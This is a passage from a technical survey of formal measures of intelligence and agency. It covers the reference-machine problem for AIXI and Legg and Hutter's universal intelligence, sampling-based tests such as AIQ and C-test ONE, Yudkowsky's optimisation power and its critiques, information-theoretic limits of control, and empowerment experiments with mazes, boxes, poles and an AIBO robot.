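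Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. AIXI with a matching dogmatic prior would also get a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. When choosing between slot machines, AIXI could stick for ever to any machine that paid something.

### AIXI at the bottom of the scale

The dogmatic prior undermines the link between AIXI and universal intelligence. Some computable policies score very close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's measure. They need only a finite table of bad actions for the early rounds, because discounting makes the later rounds negligible. AIXI with a prior that is dogmatic about such a policy imitates it, so it also scores close to the minimum.

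Leike and Hutter also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. They give a weight of 1 − ε to an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever if it is any other action. AIXI then scores at most ε, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε.

The same method can raise a score. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a universal prior under which that policy scores within ε of the maximum.

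An earlier defence of AIXI, which didn't depend on a weighting, was that it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that *every* policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Whenever a rival acts differently from a given policy, some environment rewards the given policy for ever from that point and gives the rival nothing.

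Some results about AIXI still hold. It learns to predict the consequences of the policy it follows. If it maximises only the next reward, threats about the distant future cannot affect its choices, and it succeeds at predicting sequences. Bayesian agents also approach optimal behaviour in a class of worlds where they can always return to any state, if they plan further and further ahead.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and on any reference machine its average performance approaches the best still possible from its current situation. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet the criterion by falling into a trap, where the best possible reward is low and easy to get. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the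 reference machine.

The universal intelligence of a policy also remains an exact number once someone has chosen the machine. But Leike and Hutter showed that we can't expect the number to mean much the same on every universal machine.

### The search for a natural machine

The obvious reply is that nobody would choose such contrived machines. Legg and Hutter had discussed limiting the complexity of the reference machine. Hutter had also suggested requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one, and the length limit could apply to translation in both directions.

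This would exclude the machine behind the indifference prior, on which ordinary programs need m extra bits, or a million bits for an agent that lives a million rounds. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, ordinary programs need only about seven extra bits on the dogmatic machine when ε is 0.01. A translator in the other direction has to describe the standard machine, the policy π and ε. This takes many bits if π is complicated, but very few if π is "do nothing". A limit on translator length would therefore exclude complicated dogmas more easily than simple ones. Somebody would also still have to choose the standard machine to translate to and from.

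Müller tried to find a natural choice without assuming a standard machine. He started from the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to imitate. The computer with the million built-in coin flips needs one bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary computer needs all million flips to imitate it. Müller therefore imagined a random walk among all universal computers. At each step, the current computer receives a random bit and then behaves like some computer on the remaining input, so the walk moves to that computer. If the walk settled into visiting each computer a stable fraction of the time, these fractions would be natural weights that everyone could use to average over machines.

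Müller proved that the walk never settles. There is a sequence of computers, each of which turns into the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can drift along it for ever. He compares this to a computer virus that keeps making slightly modified copies of itself.

Müller does find stable fractions for some restricted sets of computers. But relabelling the outputs of every computer in a set gives another set that works equally well, and no mathematical property favours one labelling over another. He argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine would leave the same ambiguity.

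If that is right, we need a reason from outside mathematics to prefer one reference machine over another. Hibbard proposes writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical actions and observations, because numbers describe much of the physical world and let agents recognise similar situations. He would also set a minimum program length, so that a few very simple environments couldn't account for most of the score. These choices seem sensible, but they favour agents suited to worlds like ours, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that didn't refer to any particular world.

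### Estimating the score by sampling programs

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) chose a simple reference machine and looked at how real agents would score on it. They called the resulting measure the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Legg and Veness use a sampling method that avoids calculating Kolmogorov complexity. They generate random bits until they have a complete program, run it as an environment and record the agent's total reward. A program of n bits turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a plain average over the sample has the right weights. Unlike in the original measure, every program for an environment adds to its weight, not only the shortest. Hibbard thought a suitable machine could flatten measures of this kind, although nothing suggests that Legg and Veness's machine flattens AIQ.

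The machine runs a version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. They move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, read input, write output, and begin or end a loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. The agent's recent actions go on the input tape, and the first two symbols on the output tape are the reward and the observation.

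Because some programs run forever, Legg and Veness discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps in a single round. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit. They also replaced Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward with episodes of a fixed length, because they had no way to check whether a random program respected the cap. They ran each program twice, once with the sign of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero.

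They tested six agents, using 10,000 sampled programs per test for all but the slowest. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

1. Random picks its actions at random.
2. Freq tracks the average reward for each action and ignores observations.
3. Q(0) is a standard learning algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ) extends Q(0) by passing credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
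5. HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans by simulation.

Legg and Veness expected this order. With shorter episodes, the first five kept their order, but MC-AIXI did relatively worse, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Attempts to fix this failed. More planning effort consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, but extending its memory beyond a depth of 8 didn't seem to help.

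Legg and Veness also varied the machine slightly. They tried 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, swapped the positions of reward and observation, and raised the computation limit. The ranking stayed qualitatively the same. They acknowledged that testing only one basic machine gave them "one data point", but found it encouraging that the first machine they tried had worked.

A replication by Vadinský (2018), *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, closely reproduced the scores of the four simple learners but got different values for MC-AIXI. Changing the number of available actions also seemed to affect the results, contrary to the original report. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall, but dependent on its reference machine and settings, and possibly too simple to reveal larger differences between agents.

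### A test that adapts to the agent

A year before AIQ, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argued in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) that sampling environments by Legg and Hutter's weights would be wasteful. They estimated that the sixteen or so simplest environments have about 95% of the weight. Many of these are useless for comparing agents because they always give the same reward, whatever the agent does.

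Choosing more complex environments doesn't necessarily help. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment that is simple unless the agent performs one particular sequence of n actions, which opens up a complicated part. Its complexity is high, but an agent that acts at random has only one chance in 2ⁿ of finding the complicated part, so in practice the environment looks simple.

They proposed an *anytime test*, which an examiner can stop at any moment and still get an approximate score, though more time gives a better one. The test adjusts the complexity of the environments to the agent's level, so that it doesn't give weak agents only impossible tasks or strong agents trivial ones. They intended it for children, apes, machines and even extraterrestrials. To make it workable, they changed Legg and Hutter's definition in several ways.

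- Complexity includes the logarithm of an environment's longest response time. This makes it computable over a fixed number of rounds and penalises slow environments.
- Rewards run from −1 to 1, and random behaviour must average zero in every environment.
- Environments must be *reward-sensitive*. At every point, some choice of actions must still be able to change the total reward within a set number of rounds.
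- Each environment in the sample appears only once, and all of them count equally in the final average.

These changes also block the constructions in Hibbard's and Leike and Hutter's proofs, although the anytime test came out five years before Leike and Hutter's paper. Hibbard's favoured environment would be only one of the sample. An environment that gives no reward forever after the wrong action would be excluded, because the agent could no longer affect its reward. The protection is incomplete, since a contrived machine could give short programs to a whole family of similar environments. Real environments also allow some mistakes that no later action can repair, and a test that excludes dead ends can't measure how well an agent avoids them.

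Hernández-Orallo and Dowe still list the reference machine as a parameter of their test. They expect it to matter less as the number of environments and rounds increases.

### Language models as reference machines

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) gives up the search for a neutral machine and uses language models, which predict and generate text, as reference machines. C-test ONE, the newest of these tests, asks for the next terms of a sequence. It revives the C-test of 1998, which Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built from letter series such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m.

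In the new test, a program is a hint in English. For a list that begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia, the hint might be "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The length of a hint is how surprising it is, in bits, to a model that has already seen the start of the sequence. For each hint tried, this length is added to the logarithm of the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model generates to reach the right answer. The difficulty of the sequence is the smallest of these totals. If the model can continue the sequence without a hint, as with 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, only the logarithm counts.

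A sequence enters the test only if no rival rule of similar length fits the visible terms but continues them differently. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine, 51 of 151 generated sequences passed all the checks. Hernández-Orallo gave them to twelve language models. Difficulty correlated at −0.79 with success. The models' ability scores on the test correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many existing benchmarks but includes only ten of the twelve models. The hardest sequence had a difficulty of 380 bits, while the fitted success rate of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell below a third at 190 bits. A small reference model can therefore be used to certify problems that are too hard for much stronger models.

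The choice of reference machine still affects the results. A smaller model from the same family certified only 32 sequences and tended to rate them as more difficult. Some pairs of models also swap ranks. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, Claude Haiku 4.5 keeps a fitted success rate above two thirds up to 69 bits, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite up to 59. With Microsoft's Phi-4 as the reference, the limits are 59 bits for Haiku and 71 for Flash-Lite. Chance may explain this reversal, because the two reference machines certified different sets of sequences and both sets are small. But it resembles the reversal in the keyboard example, even though nobody designed these two machines to produce one.

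Hernández-Orallo accepts that the test favours English and Western culture, but argues that a language model at least makes complexity meaningful to people. SuperARC, another test from 2026, instead uses mostly binary strings to keep cultural knowledge out. Hernández-Orallo objects that it allows rival continuations of the same string. Neither test estimates Υ itself, because predicting a sequence doesn't require an agent to explore or to deal with the results of its actions.

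### Universal intelligence or skill on one machine

A test on one machine directly measures only an agent's average performance on that machine's short programs. Legg and Veness note that if the machine resembled Lisp, a programming language built around lists, the quickest way to raise an agent's score would be to make it better at lists. The score is evidence of a more general ability if the ranking of agents holds on a very different machine, or if the score predicts success at tasks from outside the test.

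The evidence on both points is still limited. The variations on BF were minor, and the Phi-4 result suggests that agents of similar ability can swap places in the ranking. Large differences seem more robust, since any reasonable reference machine would probably rank MC-AIXI above random behaviour. The correlation with the Epoch index is encouraging, but it comes from ten language models of widely varying strength, and almost any sensible test would separate the weakest from the strongest.

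In 2011, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, compared people with a simple table-based Q-learning program. The environments had three, six or nine states with random links between them, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that these environments had the kind of simple random structure that suits algorithms. If so, the result came from the choice of environments and doesn't show that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person.

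Legg and Veness believe that a very powerful agent such as AIXI would score highly on any machine if it could first train on samples from that machine. If the test punished an ordinary AIXI's first move, training would help it learn to start differently. Training might not help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, because it would expect any departure from its policy to ruin all later episodes too. Legg and Veness expect the choice of machine to matter for weaker agents, though perhaps not enough to make a test useless.

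They also consider a machine whose short programs resemble real situations, so that each challenge would be about as likely in the test as in life. Such a machine would be far harder to build. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of energy efficiency, calls the original measure "practically uncomputable" and replaces it with something simpler, a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight. The result still depends on somebody's choice of weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) makes the same point about Υ, since adding up results from different environments assumes that they are comparable. With a list, however, anyone who disagrees with a weight can change it and recalculate the ranking.

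## Yudkowsky's optimisation power, counted in bits

Optimisation power scores a single outcome, such as a finished car or a won game of chess, by how small a target someone had to hit to get it. It requires no reference machine or collection of test environments. Yudkowsky introduced the measure in *Optimization* in September 2008 and added most of the qualifications a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

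### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

To score an outcome x, count the possible outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as x, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

OP(x) = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as x / all outcomes)

A result in the best 1/1,024 of outcomes has 10 bits of optimisation power, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Each further bit halves the fraction, so a result with 20 bits is in about the best one-millionth of outcomes.

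Suppose a hall has ten lamps, each on or off, and the caretaker wants as many on as possible. Only one of the 1,024 possible patterns has all ten on, so that outcome has 10 bits. Eleven patterns have at least nine on, so an outcome with nine on has about 6.5 bits. An outcome with every lamp off has 0 bits, because every pattern is at least as good.

The definition needs a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes, and a measure, which fixes how much each outcome counts. One such measure counts every pattern of lamps once. Counting each outcome once doesn't work when there are infinitely many, such as the possible positions of a robot arm, and it isn't always sensible when there are finitely many. Yudkowsky describes the score as the improbability of doing this well without any optimisation, and unattended lamps may not be on half the time, so the patterns may not be equally likely.

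The table gives the score in bits, assuming that if the caretaker stayed at home, each lamp would independently have a 50%, 90% or 10% chance of being on.

| Lamps on | 50% baseline | 90% baseline | 10% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 21.4 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 33.2 |

A fully lit hall can therefore have 1.5 bits or 33. Yudkowsky's main example, a Toyota Corolla, has the same problem. Almost none of the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a car, so the Corolla's score is enormous if it is compared with all of them, but much smaller if it is compared only with the ways to mix up the parts of its air conditioner.

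Luck also counts as steering. A caretaker who flips a coin for each lamp will light all ten about once in 1,024 nights, and on that night gets the same 10 bits as someone who switched them on deliberately. With the 50% baseline, coin flipping scores about 1.1 bits on average, because good nights add bits and no night scores below zero.

The score depends only on how outcomes are ranked, so the size of a gain makes no difference. The first lamp lit in a dark hall probably helps people more than any other, but it adds about 0.001 bits. The tenth adds 3.5 bits, although hardly anyone would notice it.

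### Working out what the agent wanted

An observer may have to infer the preferences from the same behaviour they are scoring. An irregular pattern of lamps would get 10 bits if the caretaker had wanted exactly that pattern. In the comments under *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson raised the problem of invented preferences, but added that it doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

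Yudkowsky replied that most things worth calling optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than people observe them, and that similar things, such as two humans, often want similar things. This makes the inference testable. Naming one pattern out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so on the first night the supposed preference explains no more than a plain record of the lamps would. If the same pattern returns on the second night, the observer has predicted 10 bits without adding to the description. Some processes have no consistent preference ranking. In evolution, one gene variant can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, and Yudkowsky doesn't count going round such a cycle as optimisation.

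A high score isn't always evidence of an optimiser, even when the preferences are clear. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* compares the measure to a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this extreme by chance alone. To judge whether an optimiser was present, one also needs the probability of the actual result given an optimiser. If every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there was none. This objection is correct, but it applies to using the score to detect optimisers, and the score can still describe how unusual the result was.

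### Legg's objection and the cost of a search

Legg argued in the comments under *Optimization* that the size of the target relative to the space isn't enough to measure an optimiser's power, because the structure of the space also affects how hard the target is to find. For example, a smooth slope that leads to the best point can make a tiny target in a gigantic space trivial to find, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the structure is absent or misleading.

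For example, in a hall with a thousand lamps, someone with a light meter can try each switch and keep the brighter position, achieving 1,000 bits in a thousand tries. Opening a safe with a million combinations takes only 20 bits but half a million tries on average, because a wrong combination gives no hint about the right one.

Another commenter suggested converting hard spaces into easy ones to make the targets comparable. Legg answered that one could list all the points in order of desirability and pick the first. But whoever made that list would already have solved the problem, so picking from it would no longer test anything.

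Yudkowsky replied that people confuse the power of an optimiser with the effort of building it. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once and could then win any number of games by pressing a button. Deep Blue still had to steer each game, so it should be compared with Kasparov, and its programmers with something like natural selection. He also argued that a mind's search order acts like a separate measure, so the solutions that come to mind first seem "obvious", as though they were probable, and people give little credit for finding them.

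Legg wrote that he knew this from his own work and that it didn't affect his point. Phil Goetz, another commenter, gave the example of finding the point closest to zero in a space with any number of dimensions. Adding dimensions makes the space arbitrarily large without making the problem harder. Legg concluded that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score on such problems without being a powerful mind "in any reasonable sense".

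Legg seems right about minds. Yudkowsky's distinction between power and effort doesn't answer him, because *Optimization* introduced the measure to quantify the power of a mind. The distinction does justify a more limited use of the measure, to describe results. A thousand lit lamps are improbable whether the method was clever or mechanical, and someone affected by the result may not care which it was.

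Yudkowsky proposed defining intelligence separately, as *efficient* optimisation, or optimisation power divided by the resources used. He called evolution stupid by this standard because human engineers use vastly less time and material. Tim Tyler objected in the comments that if nobody counts evaluations, time or resources, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which checks every possibility.

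Dividing by resources answers Tyler in principle, but it makes a poor unit because the same method scores differently on easier and harder tasks. Trying N random outcomes and keeping the best gets about log₂ N bits, so 10 bits take about a thousand tries and 20 bits about a million. That is 0.01 bits per try on the easier task and 0.00002 on the harder one. What counts as a resource is also unclear. One commenter imagined two computers locked underground on the moon, running identical software, with only one having enough energy nearby to get out. Their effects on the future would differ enormously. If the energy is part of the optimiser, the two have different power, and if it isn't, someone has to decide where the optimiser ends.

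### Defaults, averages and utilities

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post from 2023, compares several fixes. It replaces the count of outcomes with a *default distribution*, the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or took some default action. Two bits then mean that an outcome at least this good had a one in four chance by default. This works for infinite sets of outcomes and makes the number easy to interpret, but somebody still has to choose the default. A commenter on the post argued that this choice is nearly the whole problem. Getting a bottle of water is easy if one is within reach and very hard for someone who has to make it from scratch, and the measure can show that difference only if the default distribution already includes it.

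To deal with luck, the post scores an *action* by the average optimisation power of its possible outcomes. With the 50% baseline, a master switch that lights all ten lamps half the time and otherwise leaves the hall dark averages 5 bits. A switch that always lights eight lamps scores 4.2. Averaging removes the credit for a lucky night, but it requires knowing the odds of every outcome. It also ranks the unreliable switch higher, though many caretakers would prefer the reliable one.

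Flipping coins still has 1.1 bits under this version. Another commenter pointed out that the average resembles a cross-entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to describe events with a code designed for different odds. The commenter suggested a relative version, modelled on information theory, that subtracts the average score an action's outcomes would have if their own distribution were the baseline. Coin flipping then has exactly 0 bits, and the unreliable master switch has 4.5. But a saboteur who keeps every lamp off also has 0, so the relative version doesn't distinguish reliable sabotage from flipping coins.

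The remaining repairs replace the ranking with a utility function. An agent choosing between gambles needs one, because a ranking doesn't determine whether the unreliable switch is better than the reliable one. However, the units and zero point of utility are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Doubling every utility or adding 100 to all of them doesn't change the agent's choices, so it shouldn't change the measure either.

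One version in the post meets this condition by measuring utility relative to the worst outcome. It calculates what fraction of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If each lamp is worth one unit, the default expected utility is 5, and the fully lit hall contributes 10/1,024 of a unit. That is 1/512 of the total, or 9 bits.

The weakness of this version is that the score depends on the worst outcome listed, even if that outcome is impossible. Adding a fire worth −1,000 units that has no chance of happening raises the score of the fully lit hall from 9 bits to 9.99. With even worse imaginary disasters, the score approaches 10, the score from the ranking alone, because the differences between ordinary outcomes become negligible. The post says an invented disaster could make the score arbitrarily low, but that doesn't follow from the definition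 as worded.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed turning utilities into probabilities, so that each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability in a target distribution. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the cross-entropy between what happens and the target. This uses all the information in the utility function, and an impossible disaster doesn't change how two actions compare. But one unit of utility always equals one bit, so the number of bits depends on the scale chosen for utility. Raising the average from five lamps to ten is worth 5 bits if a lamp counts as one unit and 10 bits if it counts as two. The post concludes that none of the versions has all the desired properties.

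In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggested scoring a plan by the fraction of all possible plans with at least as much expected utility. Luck and the units of utility don't affect this score, but it requires a measure over plans and ignores how much better the best plans are. Quantilisers use a similar fraction to limit optimisation, choosing at random from that top fraction of plans. The score also depends on the observer's beliefs. If the agent understands the consequences better than the observer does, the observer will underestimate its plan, and the main sign of this is that the agent keeps doing better than the observer expected.

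### How much a controller has to know

Physics provides a limit on a related quantity. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much uncertainty a controller can remove from a system. An *open-loop* controller acts without looking at the system's state, like earplugs, which block sound whatever the sound is. A *closed-loop* controller measures the state and responds to it, like noise-cancelling headphones. If X is the state before the controller acts and C is the controller's choice, the theorem is

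ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

ΔH_closed is the entropy that the closed-loop controller removes, and ΔH_open is the most that any controller could remove without observing the state. The mutual information I(X;C) is how many bits of information the controller's choice carries about the state. Each of these bits lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond ΔH_open.

Touchette and Lloyd explain why in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, by treating a closed-loop controller that has just made its measurement as an open-loop controller that starts with less uncertainty. The measurement reduces the uncertainty by I(X;C) on average, and the action that follows can remove at most ΔH_open. Someone who doesn't know what the controller measured will be at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does. The argument requires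 ΔH_open to be the maximum over *all* starting distributions, because the measurement could leave the controller with any of them.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a controller that can only flip a bit or leave it alone. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, flipping it blindly leaves its entropy unchanged, so ΔH_open is 0. A controller that reads the bit first gains one bit of information and can use it to set the bit to 1 every time, which removes one bit of entropy. If the controller could force the bit to 1 whatever its value, it wouldn't need to read it. Yudkowsky's switch that saves the world works this way. The entropy still has to go somewhere, such as into a photon of waste heat.

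The theorem is most informative about systems that become less predictable on their own. In a chaotic system where uncertainty about the state doubles at every step, a controller must gather at least one bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies similar ideas to reducing drag in turbulent flow, and cites Delvenne and Sandberg's extension of the bound to more general costs than entropy. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) relates the information a controller needs to the rate at which entropy changes under the system's own dynamics.

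Removing entropy isn't the same as optimising, since a controller that reliably destroys the world also removes one bit. The theorem can also fail to show that information is needed when it plainly is. Suppose someone has to go out with an umbrella if it's raining and without one if it isn't. Doing this reliably requires checking the weather. But a person who never leaves the house makes the outcome certain without looking outside, because they fail every day. ΔH_open is then as large as it can be, so the theorem doesn't imply that the successful person knows anything.

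### What one bit of observation can unlock

Wentworth asked a version of the question that is closer to steering. An agent receives a randomly chosen goal, observes part of its environment and then acts. The bits of optimisation are the number of bits someone could learn about the goal from the outcome. This makes optimisation the capacity of a channel from goals to outcomes, which is closely related to empowerment. Wentworth conjectured that observing n more bits could add at most n bits of optimisation.

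The conjecture holds for the controller that can only flip a bit, which goes from 0 bits of optimisation to 1 by observing one bit. Wentworth found that it fails for locks. Suppose an agent can write a million-bit message into the world only if it also enters a random 50-bit password. If it has to guess, its chance of success is one in 2⁵⁰, so its capacity is about a billionth of a bit. Observing the 50 bits of the password raises its capacity to about a million bits.

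dr s (2023) argues in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* that a single bit of observation can also be worth "arbitrarily many" bits of optimisation. Suppose a million-bit message gets through only if its last bit matches a hidden coin flip. An agent that sees the coin can send nearly a million bits per message, while one that doesn't can send about half a million on average. Observing one bit therefore adds about half a million, and a longer message would increase the gain.

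The gain does have a limit relative to what the agent could do anyway. Wentworth expected one bit to roughly double the capacity, with a small extra term, and a guessing argument supports this for a fair coin. An agent that can't see the coin can assume it landed on whichever side is more useful to assume, and will be right half the time. This preserves at least half the capacity it would have had by looking, minus at most one bit because the receiver doesn't know whether the guess was right. The capacity with the coin visible is therefore at most twice the capacity without seeing it, plus two bits.

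Touchette and Lloyd's theorem holds in the password example, but only because of how it defines ΔH_open. Suppose the right password wipes a million random bits from a disk. An agent that has seen the password removes a million bits of entropy with 50 bits of information. ΔH_open is the most entropy a blind agent can remove under any starting distribution, including one where the password is already certain, so it is also a million bits. The theorem's upper limit is then 1,000,050 bits, which is too high to rule out anything of interest. If ΔH_open were calculated only for the actual situation, in which every password is equally likely, it would be close to 0 and the inequality would be false. Limiting an agent to a few bits of observation therefore doesn't limit its influence to a similar degree if those bits could contain a password.

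## Empowerment: influence as channel capacity

Empowerment uses a channel that starts from the agent's actions, rather than from a goal as Wentworth's does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in two papers in 2005. One of them, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defines it for an agent that takes several actions before it looks at the result.

### From action sequences to sensor readings

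Suppose an agent takes n actions in a row and then reads its sensor once. The sequence of actions is the input of a channel, and the final reading is the output. The *n-step empowerment* of the agent's situation is the capacity of this channel:

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S), over all distributions p(a₁, …, aₙ)

A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, S is the sensor reading after the last action, and n is the horizon. Empowerment depends on the agent's situation, which determines the probability of each reading after each sequence of actions. For example, a step north moves the agent in an open field but not when a wall blocks the way.

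As with the lamp switch, taking the maximum makes the number independent of the agent's habits. Someone who always walks north still has every option that an open field offers. Salge and colleagues add that an agent that seeks empowerment uses the distribution that achieves the maximum only to calculate how good a place is, and doesn't draw its actions from it.

In a deterministic world, each sequence leads to a single reading. Knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the reading, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the reading. This entropy is largest when all the readings the agent can bring about are equally likely. If the agent can bring about k different readings, its empowerment is therefore log₂ k. Two sequences that lead to the same reading count as one option.

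Klyubin and colleagues' simplest example is an agent on a square grid. It can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and its sensor measures its position. On open floor it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, or 61 in five steps, and walls reduce this number.

| Starting position | Cells within five steps | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 61 | 5.93 |
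| Beside a long wall | 36 | 5.17 |
| Corner of a large room | 21 | 4.39 |
| Middle of a long corridor | 11 | 3.46 |
| Dead end of a long corridor | 6 | 2.58 |
| Locked in a single cell | 1 | 0 |

The agent has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences in every row. On open floor, 221 of them return it to its starting cell, and only one takes it to the cell five steps north. If it picked each move at random, its final position would have an entropy of 5.07 bits. It could reach the full 5.93 bits by choosing one sequence for each of the 61 cells and using all 61 equally often.

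### Calculating empowerment with noise

If moves sometimes fail, one sequence can lead to several readings, and the results of different sequences overlap. Counting cells no longer gives the right answer. The standard method is then the *Blahut-Arimoto algorithm*, which Blahut and Arimoto published separately in 1972. As Salge and colleagues set it out, the algorithm improves the distribution over action sequences in rounds:

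1. Start with every sequence equally likely.
2. For each sequence a, compare the odds of its readings with the average odds over all sequences: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)].
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2^d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average of d(a) stops rising. That average is the empowerment.

Probability shifts from sequences whose results resemble the average to sequences with distinctive results. Every sequence must start with a positive probability, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied.

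Suppose the person with the perfect lamp switch can also hit the lamp, which leaves it on or off at random. In the first round, the three options are equally likely. "On" and "off" each have a d of 1 and "hit" has a d of 0, so the average is 0.67 bits. Doubling the probabilities of "on" and "off" and rescaling all three gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, with an average of 0.8. The next averages are 0.89 and 0.94, and they approach 1 bit as the probability of hitting the lamp approaches zero. Hitting the lamp adds no empowerment because it only produces, at random, one of the results that the other two options already produce.

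Each round also bounds the true capacity, which is at least the average of d(a) and at most the largest d(a). In the lamp room the largest d(a) is 1 from the start, so we know that the capacity can't exceed 1 bit before the average converges.

The algorithm's drawback is the amount of computation it requires. It needs the probability of every reading for every action sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. An agent with five actions has almost ten million possible sequences over ten steps and about 95 trillion over twenty.

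### The maze, the box and the pole

The first experiments used small deterministic worlds, where empowerment can be computed by counting the states an agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues mapped the empowerment of every cell in a ten-by-ten maze. With a horizon of one step, the values ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits, depending only on how many walls surrounded the cell. With ten steps, they ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, which corresponds to about 23 to 85 reachable cells.

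The cells with the highest ten-step empowerment tended to have the shortest average distance to all other cells. This relation is useful if it holds more widely, because average distance depends on the whole maze, while an agent can calculate its empowerment from its immediate surroundings. Anthony and colleagues later found a similar relation in other worlds, including random networks. But Salge and colleagues report that nobody had worked out when it holds. It can't hold everywhere, since the world may be different beyond the horizon.

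In the second experiment, Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an otherwise empty grid and used a horizon of five steps. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor registered the box's position.

| | Agent can't push the box | Agent can push the box |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor registers the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lowest near the box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, highest near the box |
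| Sensor doesn't register the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lowest near the box | 5.93 bits everywhere |

An immovable box puts up to three cells out of the agent's reach. A movable box adds options, since the agent can end up in the same cell with the box in different places. It can reach at most about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the sensor doesn't register the box, pushing it has no effect on the score. Klyubin and colleagues emphasise that they used the same formula in all four cases and never had to specify that boxes were interesting.

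In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues tested empowerment on a standard problem from control theory, a pole hinged to the top of a cart. The agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, in bursts of 0.06 seconds. They calculated empowerment over ten steps, with the pole's final angle as the sensor reading. For a pole starting at rest, empowerment was highest when the pole was upright. Beyond a critical angle it dropped to zero, because the pole would fall whatever the agent did.

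They then let a controller choose, at each step, the push that led to the state with the highest expected empowerment. It balanced the pole, though nobody had given it that task. A pole that leaned but was swinging back towards upright had slightly more empowerment (up to 0.07 bits) than a balanced one. The controller never settled into such a state, because no series of pushes could reach and maintain it.

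Klyubin and colleagues give the counterexample of someone who wants the pole to fall to the right, which an agent that maximises empowerment would never allow. They reply that an upright pole is still a good starting point, because it is easy to drop and hard to raise again. This is a fair defence of empowerment as preparation for an unknown goal, but it also means that the agent has to stop maximising empowerment once the goal is known, and the measure doesn't determine when to stop.

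The 2008 paper also describes an experiment with a real robot, Sony's AIBO dog. Every two seconds the robot tilted its head to a random angle and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. At intervals, the researchers put a book in front of the robot. The book changed how head movements affected the readings, so a robot that knew whether the book was there would have more empowerment than one that averaged over both cases.

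The lamp room has an extreme version of this effect. If someone secretly reverses the switch on half of all mornings, a person who knows today's wiring has 1 bit of empowerment, while a person who doesn't has 0 bits, because both switch positions are equally likely to turn the lamp on. Klyubin and colleagues call such knowledge a *context*. They used a search modelled on evolution to find a simple two-state memory that gave the robot the most empowerment. Where knowing about the book clearly raised empowerment, the best memories tended to come close to that gain, so their state carried information about whether the book was there. The researchers had designed the experiment so that the book was the only outside influence, which made it much easier to find than anything in an ordinary room.

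### Empowerment as a biological hypothesis

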